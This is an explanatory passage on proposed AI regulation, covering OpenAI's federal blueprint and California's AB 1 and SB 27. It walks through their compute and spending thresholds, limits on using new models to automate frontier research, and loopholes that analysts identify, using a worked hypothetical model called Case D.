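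OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework, whose main requirements include evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint is a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites, although it looks like a list of duties. As the dispute over loss shows, two companies cannot publish comparable reports until someone settles which text they use and how they divide it into tokens.

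A proposed state ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, combines more tests than any of the laws in force. It lists six measures of scale:

- a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products;
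- training compute above 10^26 FLOP, or a figure that a commission may adjust;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

It then adds a separate "Frontier Capability Requirement" for the systems that the company controls.

AB 1 and SB 27 reached the California legislature on 7 December, the first day of its new session, with the state attorney general's support. Mowshowitz says they carry out the recommendations of the November report and in places go further. He says AB 1 lowers SB 53's threshold to 10^25 FLOP, strengthens enforcement, treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and places evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could partly address the weakness of capability tests, because they would see how a company uses its strongest models, not only the version it offers for testing.

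SB 27 is meant to slow AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that its strictest duties apply to a "very large frontier developer", which must meet two conditions:

- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay.
- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

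From 1 April 2027, such a company could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research, and would have to wait a set period after finishing a new frontier model before using it to automate that research. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the period. It would also require monthly reports on how the company divides its compute among reducing risks, doing research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

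The spending test addresses a weakness in SB 53's reliance on revenue, since a start-up with no revenue can still spend $1 billion of investors' money. But Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, warn that only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP counts. If a company spent $1.5 billion on research, including $600 million on models below that threshold, only $900 million would count and it would escape the strictest duties.

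The limit on research compute has a similar weakness, since each developer may choose how to measure operations. A company might use 100 chips for research and 100 newer chips, each with three times the peak speed, to serve customers. Research would then take half of its computing if measured in chip-hours, but only a quarter if measured by peak speed. Independent verification of developers' reports would not begin until 1 October 2028, a year and a half after the limit took effect.

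### Case D under the two California bills

A company with $20 billion in revenue trained Case D with 8×10^25 FLOP. SB 53 does not treat the model as a frontier model, but AB 1 would, because its training compute is eight times the new threshold. If AB 1 keeps SB 53's revenue threshold, the company would also be far above it and would have the full set of duties. Reaching this result would not require measuring the model's ability.

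Under SB 27, D would again be a frontier model. Its developer would almost certainly meet the $1 billion test, given its revenue and position at the frontier. The developer could sell D to customers immediately but could not use it to automate frontier research until the waiting period ended.

The company could then train a second model with 9×10^24 FLOP and use that for its research instead. Lifland and colleagues consider this the bill's main loophole. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model below 10^25 FLOP to outperform the older, larger models that the company could use after a delay of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. Without the exemption, the waiting period would apply to any model the company wanted to use for frontier research, and officials would have to decide which work counts as frontier research.
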